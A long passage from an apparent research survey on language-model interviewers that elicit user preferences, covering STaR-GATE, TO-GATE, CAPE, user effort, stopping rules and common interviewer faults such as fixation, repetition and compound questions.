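Steps 4 and 5 include the interviewer's own answers because, when Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on questions alone, it lost its ability to answer. It responded to Zara's reply with more questions, and its win rate fell. They also tried training on GPT-4's reference answers, but those contain persona details that never came up in the conversation. The model learned to make up personal details, such as when it advised Zara to rehearse with "your pet python, Nimbus".

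Gains were smaller when other models played the user, reaching 65% with Mistral 7B and peaking at 62% with Gemma 7B. The interviewer had apparently adapted somewhat to the simulated user it was trained with. Replacing GPT-4 made little difference in an exploratory run. Llama 3 8B acted as interviewer, simulated user and writer of the reference answers, and won 65% of comparisons after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the reference answers.

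### Learning from bad interviews too

STaR-GATE discards nine of every ten conversations, so the model never sees what a bad interview looks like. *TO-GATE* (2025) keeps the worst conversation as well as the best, and trains the model to prefer the best one. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. For the questions, the loss to minimise is

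$$L_c=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(q_w)}{\pi(q_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l)}\right)$$

where $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the questions from the best and worst conversations, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives them, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed earlier version, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good questions over the bad ones by more than the earlier version did. The function $\sigma$ is the same as in OPEN, but here it compares two sets of questions instead of two articles.

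A second loss, $L_o$, does the same for the final responses, and the total is a weighted average:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}L_c+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}L_o$$

TO-GATE used the same kind of personas and requests as STaR-GATE, and GPT-4 again judged the responses. GPT-4 tends to favour a response because of its position, so it judged every pair in both orders. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the untrained one.

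| Model | Trained model's response first | Trained model's response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 82.00% | 65.67% | 73.83% |
| Preference optimisation alone | 73.66% | 49.00% | 61.33% |
| TO-GATE | 89.90% | 76.33% | 83.15% |

Switching the order changed the scores by 14 to 25 points, while TO-GATE's average lead over STaR-GATE was about nine. A comparison that used only one order could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. But TO-GATE wins in both positions, so the ranking doesn't depend on the order.

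Preference optimisation alone did worse than STaR-GATE. TO-GATE first trains on good conversations, much as STaR-GATE does, and then learns from the contrast between good and bad ones. The paper suggests that without the first stage, the model learns too much from the noise in its own early interviews. In a separate test, removing the part that learns from bad questions lowered the win rate by 5.65 points, and removing the separate weight for responses lowered it by 2.12.

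The best balance between questions and responses is unclear. The paper reports setting $\lambda$ to 0.33, which puts three quarters of the weight on questions, but it tests only values from 1 to 6. The best of these was 2, which puts two thirds of the weight on responses. As in STaR-GATE, no people answered the questions or judged the responses.

### Training the order of questions

STaR-GATE and TO-GATE evaluate a conversation by the answer it leads to and let the model choose the order of its questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) sets the order directly, with broad questions before specific ones.

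The system builds its training data from complete profiles. For example, one profile of a film fan lists genres, subgenres, themes, humour and favourite directors. A language model ranks these entries from general to specific and writes a question for each. The system then removes the entries one at a time, starting with the most specific, and at each step records the remaining profile with the question that would recover the entry just removed.

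In this example, the question about directors is paired with a profile that lacks only the directors and one even more specific entry, and the question about genres is paired with an empty profile. The researchers trained Gemma 7B to produce the question paired with each partial profile, so it asks a new user, whose profile is empty, about genres first. The paper compares this to diffusion models, which learn to create images by reversing a process that gradually turns them into noise.

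In the test, the trained model asked a simulated user up to ten questions about films. The researchers then compared the profile it built with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

The model also learned what order to ask its questions in. On average, genre, film era and decade came up early, directors and tone later, and special effects and atmosphere last. The broad questions seem to have helped most, since the best version gathered broad information in the first five turns and moved to details in the sixth or seventh.

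These results don't show that broad-to-specific is the best order, because the researchers built that order into the training data and didn't compare the model with one trained on another order. They also scored how well the model recovered the text of a profile, not how well it predicted which film someone would choose. A question about special effects could help the model recover another line of the profile without changing any recommendation.

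The user in the test was again a language model, and the researchers had trained it on the same generated questions. Replacing it with Gemini, a larger model without that training, lowered the scores and left more questions unanswered. Some of the improvement therefore depends on a simulated user that is good at finding answers in a written profile, and real people don't have such a profile.

### Using what earlier users wanted

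A new user's answer can also help predict preferences the interviewer hasn't asked about, if those preferences tended to be correlated among earlier users. The *Cold-Start* study (February 2026) builds on this idea. "Cold start" means the system has no history for the user.

The users in the study have a problem to solve, such as a medical question, and differ in how they want the answer explained. Each problem comes with 15 criteria, such as conversational tone, formal definitions and real-world examples, and a user cares about only two to four of them. The system can ask about five, so if it chose them at random, most of its questions would be about criteria the user doesn't care about.

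The method, called CAPE in the published version, first uses the complete profiles of many users to learn how the criteria are related. For a new user, it picks a criterion, asks for a rating from 1 to 5, updates its estimates for all the other criteria and repeats. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and gives it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

One version of the method sorts people into types, which makes the calculation easy to follow. In an invented example, half of earlier users were casual and half formal. Only 10% of casual users gave conversational tone a 1, compared with 70% of formal users. When a new user gives it a 1, the probability that she is formal rises from 0.5 to $0.7/(0.7+0.1)=0.875$. If formal users rate formal definitions at 4.5 on average and casual users at 2, the system's estimate of her rating for formal definitions rises from 3.25 to about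 4.2, although it hasn't asked her about them. The version that worked best in the study replaces the types with a linear regression for each criterion.

The study compared CAPE with several alternatives. The population-average baseline asks nothing and uses the typical user's profile. The reinforcement-learning baseline trains Llama 3.1 8B to ask questions and rewards it at the end for how well the final answer suits the user. The prompting baseline uses the same Llama model without training. In the table, a score of 0 represents a generic answer and 100 represents an answer written with the user's full profile.

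| Method | Medical | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Population average | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The paper emphasises the comparison between CAPE, which averages 80.8, and reinforcement learning, which averages 68.5. For a builder, the more useful comparison is with the population average, which scores 75.5 without asking any questions. CAPE's five questions therefore added about five points. Most of the benefit came from knowing what earlier users wanted, and the prompted model's very low scores are probably due as much to lacking that information as to asking poor questions.

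Reinforcement learning did badly because the reward comes only at the end and doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 criteria there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions, so trial and error is slow. The trained model settled on a fixed list of questions. In one medical task, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions. When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE's next question differed between them 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning.

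Such training can also go wrong when the simulated user cooperates too readily. In a variant where the simulated user gave fuller answers, the reinforcement-learning model began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by preferences the user had never mentioned. The simulated user went along with this, so the training didn't correct the habit.

How CAPE chose its questions made very little difference. The paper tested it with random questions, expected information gain, uncertainty sampling and slightly randomised versions of the last two. On the judge's 1-to-5 scale, random questions scored about 0.01 below the best method in each domain. On another measure, calculated questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the full profile, and random ones closed 21%. Choosing questions by calculation saved the user about one question.

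This seems to conflict with Handa and colleagues' finding that calculated questions beat GPT-4's. But they didn't test random questions, so the formula may have won because GPT-4 chose badly. The systems also differ in how much they can infer from an answer. CAPE uses the relationships between criteria, so almost any answer about one improves its estimates of the others. OPEN's prior treats the ten topics as unrelated, so an answer about sport and cooking doesn't improve its estimates for politics, and a poorly chosen question is more likely to be wasted.

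The *Cold-Start* study used only simulated users, who gave short, consistent answers. The paper acknowledges that real people's preferences can be noisy, inconsistent or still changing. One odd answer could mislead CAPE more than a GATE interviewer, because that answer changes CAPE's estimates for every related criterion at once.

CAPE also needs complete profiles from earlier users, which a new app won't have. The app could begin with a prior from a language model, as OPEN does, and learn the relationships between preferences as more people answer. To learn them, it would have to ask some early users about every criterion, including the ones they don't care about.

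## How much effort the interview asks of the user, and when to stop

An app that asked its first users about every criterion would tire them out. Even a short interview takes time and concentration, and the user has to type her answers and remember or decide what she wants. Li and colleagues combine all of this into a single term in their objective, $C(s)$, which they suggest measuring by the number of words she types or the time she spends.

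Words and minutes are easy to count, but these counts can miss much of the user's effort. A reader who plays tennis could type forty words about her serve without much thought, because she often complains about it. "Would you read satire about politics?" takes one word to answer, but she may have to think for a while, because she likes satire but avoids politics. A beginner may need a term explained before she can answer at all.

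### How demanding people found the interviews

Researchers usually measure mental effort by asking people about it, often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers often combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, the same range as the workload scores in the TiCoder study.

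Li and colleagues used only the question about mental demand, with answers from 1 ("Very Little") to 7 ("Very High"). Participants answered it right after the interview or after writing their prompt, before they saw any test cases. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt. Labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the least demanding.

The ratings appear only in a bar chart, the text gives no significance tests for them, and no participant tried both an interview and a prompt. The question's wording also differed between groups. Prompt writers rated how demanding it was to write their answer, while everyone else, including the people who labelled articles, rated how demanding "interacting with the chatbot" was. Someone who found a five-minute chat tedious but easy would have given it a low score for demand.

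The rating also doesn't include time. Prompt writers could submit their text as soon as they were satisfied, whereas the chatbot kept asking questions until five minutes were up. An interview could therefore feel easier per minute but require more effort overall. In the OPEN study, participants rated the methods as about equally demanding, so it is not well established that interviews take less effort than other methods.

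Answering a model's questions can feel easier than writing a prompt because the model takes over deciding which facts about the user matter and when she has said enough. A yes-or-no question requires only one judgement from her, but to answer an open-ended question she still has to search her memory and find the words.

An interviewer can also create work that a prompt writer would never have done. Li and colleagues asked participants how much the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered before. Participants gave higher ratings on the stolen loaf and email address tasks than on the news article task. A person who has never wondered whether it is wrong to steal bread that would otherwise go to waste has to make up her mind on the spot. This may be the most useful part of the interview, but it also takes effort, and neither the word count nor the time spent measures how much.

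### Seconds per question

*ProCompNav* measured how long people took to answer each question from a robot looking for one particular object, such as a cabinet. In an online test, 20 people answered the questions while looking at a picture of the object. Their median response time was 9.25 seconds for open-ended questions and 2.69 seconds for questions with buttons for yes, no and don't know. All 20 preferred the buttons, choosing them in 96 of 100 side-by-side comparisons.

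Typing probably accounts for only part of the extra six and a half seconds, because the median open answer was a single word of three Korean characters. Users must have spent the rest reading the question and working out what to say.

The number of questions also favoured the buttons. The questions came from the logs of two different systems, and each participant answered 27 open-ended questions but only 13 with buttons. At the median time per question, that comes to roughly four minutes against 35 seconds. Some participants may have preferred the buttons simply because there were about half as many questions.

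In a further test, 20 people answered three yes-or-no questions while the robot explored, once with the questions about a minute apart and once with all three together after nearly three minutes. The total waiting time was about the same, and participants could do other things while they waited. Fourteen preferred the batch. If people had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have happened about 12% of the time, so the preference for batches is much less certain than the preference for buttons. Median response times were close, at 5.28 seconds for the batch and 6.27 for the spaced questions.

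These times do not transfer directly to interviews about preferences. The participants could answer a question such as whether there was a TV on top of the cabinet by looking at the picture in front of them. They did not have to remember past behaviour, weigh two wishes against each other or form a new opinion. For a question about taste, 2.69 seconds is probably close to the minimum. I expect yes-or-no questions to stay faster, since Li and colleagues' participants also found them easy, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

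The number of questions may not transfer to other interviews. The robot has a short list of candidates, and one answer can rule out several cabinets. An interviewer that learns someone's reading tastes has no such list, so it may need many more yes-or-no questions to learn as much as it would from one good open answer. The participants were also unpaid Korean volunteers in their twenties and thirties, recruited through colleagues and acquaintances.

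The result about batches matters most for an assistant that interrupts its user whenever it is unsure. It matters less for a GATE interview, which already asks its questions in one sitting. Spreading those questions out would let the app ask the reader about a real article while she has it in front of her, an advantage the robot study could not show. It would also give her time to form a view, which Saracay and colleagues' account of non-experts suggests she may need.

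### Comparisons, a questionnaire and spoken feedback

Effort matters more when typing or clicking is physically hard. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis, aged 45 on average, who watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. The aim was to learn how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how close it should come. Everyone tried three methods, in varying order:

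- A questionnaire asked for a setting in each of seven situations.
- Pairwise questions asked which of two robot behaviours the person preferred, with a limit of 30 minutes.
- Free feedback let people watch the task in stages and say or type whatever they thought. A language model then turned the remarks into rules, for instance that the robot should keep further away when it approaches the user's side.

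Comparing every pair of the 18 options would have taken 153 choices. Participants made about 41 in the 30 minutes, or roughly one every 44 seconds, and at that rate the full set would have taken nearly two hours. The number of pairs grows quickly because $m$ options make $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the options to 36 would make 630 pairs.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the free feedback 6 minutes 16 seconds. People's remarks averaged 73 words and ranged from 4 to 226. Free feedback scored better than the pairwise questions on every NASA-TLX scale the study used. It also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and how well people thought they had done, although it took longer.

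Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free feedback than for the questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was still exhausted from the pairwise questions they had just finished. Without that person, free feedback did better on these scales too. But with ten participants, removing one can easily change the order of two close averages, and the paper reports no test statistics for the workload scores.

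The pairwise method was also unusually demanding because it was meant to show participants every pair. A system that calculates which pairs to ask about, as OPEN does, would not need to. Shankar and colleagues argue that even such systems ask too much of this group, but they did not test one. They also did not compare the accuracy of the three methods, partly because nobody finished the pairwise questions. Participants agreed that the robot's settings, which came from their own feedback, suited them.

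Free feedback is closer to a user-written prompt from someone who has just watched examples than to an interview, since nobody asked follow-up questions. It may have taken little effort for its length because participants could react to what the robot did without having to imagine it. An interviewer that makes up an article and asks the user to react to it gives similar help.

Questions with similar formats can also take very different amounts of time to answer. The choice between two robot behaviours and the question about the cabinet both allow only a few answers, but each robot choice took 44 seconds, about 16 times as long as the cabinet question. Participants presumably had to watch or imagine two behaviours and weigh speed against distance. Choosing between two news headlines would take less time, and choosing between two full drafts might take more.

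### What happens to attention afterwards

Answering questions can also change how much effort the user makes after getting the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a group dinner, with an assistant's help. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two options and the drawbacks of both. The other half got a recommendation straight away. Each person did three tasks, and two of the three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

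Participants found the questions easy to answer. They rated the extra effort 2.8 on average on a seven-point scale, and 17% rated it 5 or more. The table gives the averages for the work that followed.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0* |
| Time deciding what to change (seconds) | 81.0 | 60.4* |
| Mental demand of judging it (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
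| Many requirements to keep track of (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.9* |
| Attention spread over several aspects (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1* |

The questions appear to have saved about 46 seconds of reading and deciding per task. Zheng and colleagues do not report how long people took to answer the questions, so there may have been no saving overall. The number of sources that people opened didn't differ significantly.

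Participants saved some of the time by checking less than they needed to. Those who had answered questions spent no longer on recommendations that broke a requirement than on correct ones, and they felt less need to check. A builder who measures only time would count this as a benefit. The mental-demand rating hardly changed, so it would not have shown that people were paying less attention.

### Do longer interviews keep helping?

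Li and colleagues inferred that their interviews stall after a quick start because the lead over other methods was less clear in the final *p(correct)*. But the lead could also shrink if the other methods caught up while the interviews kept improving. Extending the curves that ended early to the five-minute mark may also have made them look flatter. The TiCoder simulations are clearer evidence that gains slow after a quick start, since most of the gain came from the first question.

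Much longer interviews have not reliably helped. In the one-hour interviews by Su and colleagues, three to five adaptive follow-ups came after ten main questions and raised accuracy on the dilemmas by only 0.005, with a confidence interval from −0.017 to +0.027. People who wrote more gave relevant evidence on more of the dilemmas, but the predictions for them were no better. The main questions hadn't helped either, so there were no early gains that later leveled off.

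The follow-ups did help with Myers-Briggs types. The model's two guesses included a correct type 33% of the time when it had only the ten main answers, and 54% of the time when it also had the follow-ups. The value of an extra question therefore depends on what the system has to predict, and a builder can't tell from a transcript alone whether an interview is long enough.

More information can make predictions worse. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark, tests whether a model can predict what a particular person believes and how new evidence would change that belief. According to Su and colleagues, *HugAgent* shows that predictions do not improve steadily as models receive more information about the person. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) similarly reports that models' scores showed no consistent trend as they received more of a person's other beliefs, and mostly fell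 once they received more than 50. The paper suggests that the models may struggle to combine so much information.

A five-minute interview produces far fewer than 50 answers, so this shouldn't be a problem for a simple GATE interviewer. It could affect an assistant that adds to the same transcript for months, in which case the easiest fix may be to shorten what the predictor reads. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also notes that more information about a person does not necessarily make predictions more accurate. According to Su and colleagues, the paper's comparison found adaptive interviews no better than fixed questionnaires for predicting marketing ratings. If that holds elsewhere, a user who could complete a questionnaire in four minutes gains nothing from a longer conversation.

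### A rule for stopping

The cost-and-alignment objective leads to a simple rule. Another minute of interview adds $\alpha\,\Delta C$ to the total, where $\Delta C$ is what that minute costs the user. For yes-or-no decisions, a rise of $\Delta p$ in the average *p(correct)* takes $\beta\,\Delta p$ off the total. The minute is worthwhile if the total is expected to fall:

$$\beta\cdot\mathbb{E}[\Delta p]>\alpha\cdot\Delta C\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta p]>c,\quad c=\frac{\alpha\,\Delta C}{\beta}$$

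Here $c$ is the smallest rise in *p(correct)* that would justify another minute of the interview. The interviewer should stop when the expected rise from the next minute is less than $c$.

A builder can get a rough $c$ by asking how much harm a mistake does to the user. Suppose the news app will show the tennis reader 1,200 headlines over a month, and each one it gets wrong wastes five seconds of her time. If *p(correct)* is roughly the share of headlines the app gets right, a rise of 0.01 prevents 12 mistakes and saves her one minute. A minute of interview then saves her more time than it takes if it raises *p(correct)* by more than 0.01, so $c=0.01$. If the app showed her only 120 headlines, $c$ would be 0.1, and almost no interview would be worth her time. A lawyer's document filter would have a far smaller $c$, because each mistake does more harm.

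The next table applies $c=0.01$ to the two invented methods from the area-under-the-curve example. Method A learns quickly and method B learns slowly.

| Minutes | A: gain | A: gain minus cost | B: gain | B: gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | **0.07** | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.05** |

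With method A, the rule works well. Minutes one to three each add more than 0.01, the fourth adds nothing, and the interview ends at its best point. With method B, the rule fails, because the first minute adds nothing and the interview would end before it began. Yet five minutes of B are worth 0.05 after costs. Looking one minute ahead is safe only when each minute adds less than the one before, and uneven gains break that condition. The remedy is to look several minutes ahead and continue if any longer interview would pay:

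$$\max_{k\ge1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[p_{t+k}]-p_t-k\,c\Big)>0$$

where $p_t$ is the average *p(correct)* after $t$ minutes and $k$ is the number of extra minutes.

The expected gain isn't known in advance, so the builder has to estimate it. One way is to interview a pilot group for longer than necessary, have them judge held-out cases, and plot the average gain after each minute. This gives a sensible fixed length, but it doesn't account for some users having more interests to cover than others.

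A builder could also estimate the value of each question for the individual user. At the end of the worked interview, the predictor gave the long profile of a professional's serve a probability of 0.35. If its probabilities are well calibrated, its expected *p(correct)* on that article is $0.35^2+0.65^2=0.545$. Suppose the interviewer could ask about one more invented article, a long piece on serving, and that a "yes" would raise the profile's probability to 0.9 and a "no" would lower it to 0.1. (These numbers are consistent only if the predictor assigns "yes" a probability of about 31%.) Either answer would raise the expected *p(correct)* to $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, a gain of 0.275.

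The average gain depends on how often such articles appear. If one headline in 16 is a long piece of this kind, the gain is about 0.017. The ten seconds the question takes count as a loss of about 0.0017, so the interviewer should ask it. If only one headline in 200 is like this, the gain is about 0.0014 and the question isn't worth asking. The interview can end when no remaining question passes this test.

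The same calculation helps choose between question types. If the times from the robot study carried over, an open-ended question would have to bring more than three times the gain of a yes-or-no question to be the better use of her time. It may often do so, since one open-ended answer can cover many articles.

The calculation depends on a predictor whose probabilities are well calibrated. An overconfident predictor would underestimate the value of further questions and end the interview too early, and GPT-4's probabilities in the GATE experiment were probably not well calibrated. A pilot group can show whether the predicted gains appeared.

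Each minute also takes more effort as the user tires, and as Shankar and colleagues' exhausted participant shows, the strain can carry over into the next task. A builder should therefore expect to stop somewhat earlier than a constant $c$ implies, and let the user skip a question or leave at any time. Li and colleagues' participants could skip questions that were too broad or uncomfortable. If the questions that matter most for the predictions come first, a user who leaves after two minutes has still answered them.

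## Faults in the interviewer's conduct and how to spot them

An interviewer can ask the wrong questions even in an interview of the right length, and this may not show in an average score. Mixtral came close to GPT-4 on Li and colleagues' article task, yet it spent more than ten turns of one interview on a subject the user had mentioned once. Faults like this are easy to see in a transcript.

### Fixation

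Mixtral opened that interview by asking about the user's hobbies and any articles they had read on them. The user loved post-apocalyptic fiction but couldn't recall any articles. Mixtral then asked about non-fiction on societal collapse, about the influence of such fiction on disaster planning, and about shelters, food storage and water purification. The user said no each time. Ten turns later, Mixtral was still asking about imagined societies, and the user asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral said that was great, then asked whether the user had read about running as a way to build resilience "in a post-apocalyptic scenario", and the user replied, "Interesting, but no".

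In the transcript excerpts that Li and colleagues print, the user reveals two clear interests, the second only by interrupting. The prompt had told Mixtral to aim for breadth and keep probing different types of interests, so the instruction alone was not enough to make this model do so.

In a transcript, fixation looks like several questions in a row that share an unusual word and all get the answer no. Neither sign is enough on its own, because three questions in a row about tennis may be a sensible follow-up, and someone with narrow tastes will often say no.

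Li and colleagues did not test a remedy. The program, rather than the prompt, could limit how many questions in a row are about one subject, for example by adding a line to the prompt that closes the subject after two questions. In simulations of SparkMe, Anugraha and colleagues found that their interviewer usually covered a subtopic well enough in one or two questions, which suggests that a limit of two would lose little.

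Changing the model might also help, but the effect is hard to predict. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) had 11 open models judge whether pieces of information were worth pursuing for a given purpose. Most pairwise correlations between the models' judgements fell between 0.20 and 0.60. In one case, the models judged an argument about multi-party systems for the purpose of opposing collectivism. The smallest Llama model gave a probability of 0.97 that the argument was worth pursuing, while the Qwen models gave a probability at or near zero. A builder who changes the model should therefore read a new set of transcripts.

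The interviewer needs a separate rule for requests to change the subject, such as the user's request to talk about running. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) includes a prompt that gives whatever the respondent brings up priority over the questionnaire. That rule would have led Mixtral to ask about running, but it could also have kept it on post-apocalyptic fiction, which the user had brought up too. It would be safer for the interviewer to ask only one or two questions about a subject the user mentions, and to change the subject whenever the user asks. The same prompt has the interviewer ask at the end whether there is anything they have not yet discussed, which gives a user who is too polite to interrupt a chance to mention running.

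### Repetition and deafness

The OPEN study compared OPEN's calculated questions with open-ended questions that GPT-4 wrote from a prompt much like Li and colleagues'. Of the 39 people who answered the open-ended questions, one said the chatbot "continued to ask the same exact question in the same way". Another felt that it missed much of what they had typed, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues confirmed the complaints in these users' transcripts but don't report how many interviews had the problem. It can't have ruined most of them, given how well open-ended questions did in that study.

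The model may repeat questions partly because the researchers ran GPT-4 at temperature 0. A short answer changes the transcript very little, so the most probable next question may be the one the model has just asked.

An interviewer may also repeat itself because it has nothing left to ask. MimiTalk and Interview-GPT, two of the systems that Anugraha and colleagues compared with SparkMe, often repeated questions once they had used up their list of topics. Neither has a rule for stopping, so the researchers let them run for up to 72 turns. Repeats only at the end of a transcript suggest that the interview is too long, while repeats in the middle suggest that the interviewer is not using the answers.

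Newer models can repeat themselves less obviously, by asking in new words about preferences the user has already stated. In Saracay and colleagues' test of shopping agents, a user asked for an ensemble film from the 1970s or 80s with a strong female lead and only mild action. GPT-5.2 asked whether the genre was a hard requirement, and later how strict the user was about the female lead. Saracay and colleagues list such questions among the reasons no model recovered more than 54% of what the user wanted.

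The usual remedy for repeated questions is to show the model the ones it has already asked, as GATE does. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* reports that this helped a trained questioner avoid repeats but could make an untrained one worse, because its new questions revealed little.

A stricter remedy is to check each question before the user sees it. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes an interviewer whose final step rejects any question that means much the same as an earlier one, even in different words. The 246 people it interviewed rated its questions highly for relevance, but those ratings don't isolate the effect of the check. The check probably wouldn't have rejected GPT-5.2's questions, because each was about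 a different preference.

Ignoring the user's answers is a harder fault to judge from a transcript. An interviewer that aims for breadth will often not follow up on a detail, but the predictor will still read it. Ignoring answers does harm when the interviewer asks for something the user has already said, or when the user notices that details get no response and stops giving them.

### Compound questions

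A compound question asks for two or more things at once. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often InterviewBot, a thin layer around a 2025 voice version of GPT-4o, asks them. The researchers gave it an outline and a short prompt that included an instruction to ask one question at a time. They deliberately did little to tune the prompt because they wanted to see the model's default behavior.

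Fifteen students at a US university talked to the bot over Zoom for 15 to 30 minutes about their use of AI tools. A researcher then interviewed each student for about 20 minutes about the experience. Two researchers classified all 428 of the bot's turns and settled every disagreement by discussion. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 66 (28.7%) contained more than one. Participants frequently answered the first question and left the rest unanswered.

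Zhang and colleagues call this information loss and found three other kinds of breakdown. In one session, the bot ended the interview while the participant was still talking. The bot's long pauses left people unsure whether it was still active. It also cut people off because it treated their pauses as the end of a turn. The last two come from real-time speech and shouldn't affect a typed interview much, though a slow model could still leave a user waiting. Compound questions may also do less harm in text, where the user can reread them.

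The bot asked for an example or an elaboration in only 21 turns (4.9%). This is a lower bound, because the researchers classified a question with several parts as compound even if one part was a request for detail. Another 27.1% of turns were bare acknowledgements, which several participants found hollow. They felt listened to when the bot paraphrased their answer, which it did in 7.0% of turns.

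A paraphrase can go beyond what the user said. When a student described how consulting firms might use AI, the bot replied that this could "definitely speed up learning processes" before asking about drawbacks. In an interview about preferences, a remark like that could add to the transcript an opinion the user never held.

Answer length did not reveal these faults, since the median answer was 18.4 words with the bot and 18.6 with the human interviewer. Zhang and colleagues studied one model version and did not measure agreement between the two coders, so the percentages are a rough guide to what other interviewers will do.

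Because the instruction failed, Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, checking each question before the bot speaks it. The check would run while the participant is still talking, to avoid a delay. *Disclose with Care* (2026), which presents an interview chatbot with privacy controls, gives the wording for such a check. A second prompt reviews each follow-up message and can trigger a new one unless the message contains exactly one question on the current topic.

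An interviewer's question should count as more than one if a user could answer one part and leave the other blank. A program that only counts question marks would miss many of these cases. For example, Mixtral's opening question, about hobbies and any articles the user had read on them, has one question mark but needs two answers.

### Unfocused choice of questions

Some participants in the OPEN study chose between pairs of articles that GPT-4 had picked without any calculation. One wrote that, to pinpoint their interests, the questions "should have been comparing my previous choices together as well".

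An interviewer that always moves on to fresh subjects never learns which of a reader's favourites matters more to her. Suppose it asks the tennis reader to choose between tennis and politics, then between cooking and business, and she picks tennis and cooking. Four subjects have 24 possible orders of preference, and six of them fit her answers. If the six are equally likely, asking her to choose between tennis and cooking rules out three of them whatever she says, and reveals her favourite. Asking about tennis and business is less useful, because she would pick tennis in five of the six orders.

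In a transcript of pairwise questions, one sign of a faulty interview is that the interviewer never asks the user to choose between two options they preferred in earlier questions. Users may not notice the problem in time to report it. Participants felt that GPT-4's pairwise questions had covered their preferences well, but they rated the coverage significantly lower after seeing the test articles.

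Calculating which question to ask next is the remedy with the best evidence, since OPEN's pairwise questions beat GPT-4's. But a question can be informative and still useless. De Lima and Yang give the example of a recruiter who asks a candidate whether they would relocate, or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can supply one bit of information, but only the answer about relocating matters to the recruiter. Any interviewer that chooses questions by information gain has the same problem if its list of features is badly chosen.

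### Whether tracking coverage helps

An interviewer that records what it has covered should be less likely to fixate or repeat itself. SparkMe's note-taking model marks a subtopic as complete when it judges that the user has said enough about it. The interviewer receives the list of subtopics before every question and can ask for more detail, follow up on something unexpected or move to an unfinished subtopic. Every two turns, the planning model simulates how the conversation might continue.

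The simulated tests used 200 invented users and a guide with 48 subtopics about AI at work. SparkMe's lead in coverage depended on the model behind it. It led every other system with a Qwen model, but with GPT-4.1-mini it scored 0.977 while three of the four others scored between 0.988 and 0.995. It still had the highest utility, a score that rewards coverage and unexpected themes and subtracts a penalty for each extra question. With a capable model, tracking may therefore help more by shortening interviews than by increasing coverage.

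Anugraha and colleagues then assigned 70 workers from seven professions to an interview with either SparkMe or MimiTalk, the strongest of the other systems. Afterwards, the workers rated the interviews from 1 to 5. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also rated 20 transcripts without knowing which system had produced them.

| Rating (1–5) | Rated by | SparkMe | MimiTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
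| Coverage | Participants | 4.37* | 3.14 |
| Depth | Participants | 4.06* | 3.09 |
| Adapting to answers | Participants | 4.09* | 3.49 |
| Clarity of questions | Participants | 4.14 | 3.89 |
| Building on what the person said | Experts | 4.00* | 2.95 |
| Asking for useful detail | Experts | 3.85* | 2.70 |
| Leaving the person to frame the answer | Experts | 3.75 | 4.20 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The experts often disagreed about a transcript's score, but all five rated SparkMe higher for building on answers.

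The results suggest that SparkMe ignored interviewees' answers less often than MimiTalk did. The evidence on repetition is only descriptive. The experts more often described MimiTalk as repeating material it had covered or moving past answers worth exploring, but the study does not report how many questions were repeated. The experts also said that SparkMe sometimes asked long, multi-part or heavily framed questions. MimiTalk's questions were generally shorter and more neutral.

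The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, because Anugraha and colleagues class MimiTalk as aware of coverage too, along with StorySage, which came last with the Qwen model. A better clue is that SparkMe covered the guide more efficiently when they removed its planner or told the planner to ignore unexpected themes, so the tracker and the interviewer seem to be enough for that.

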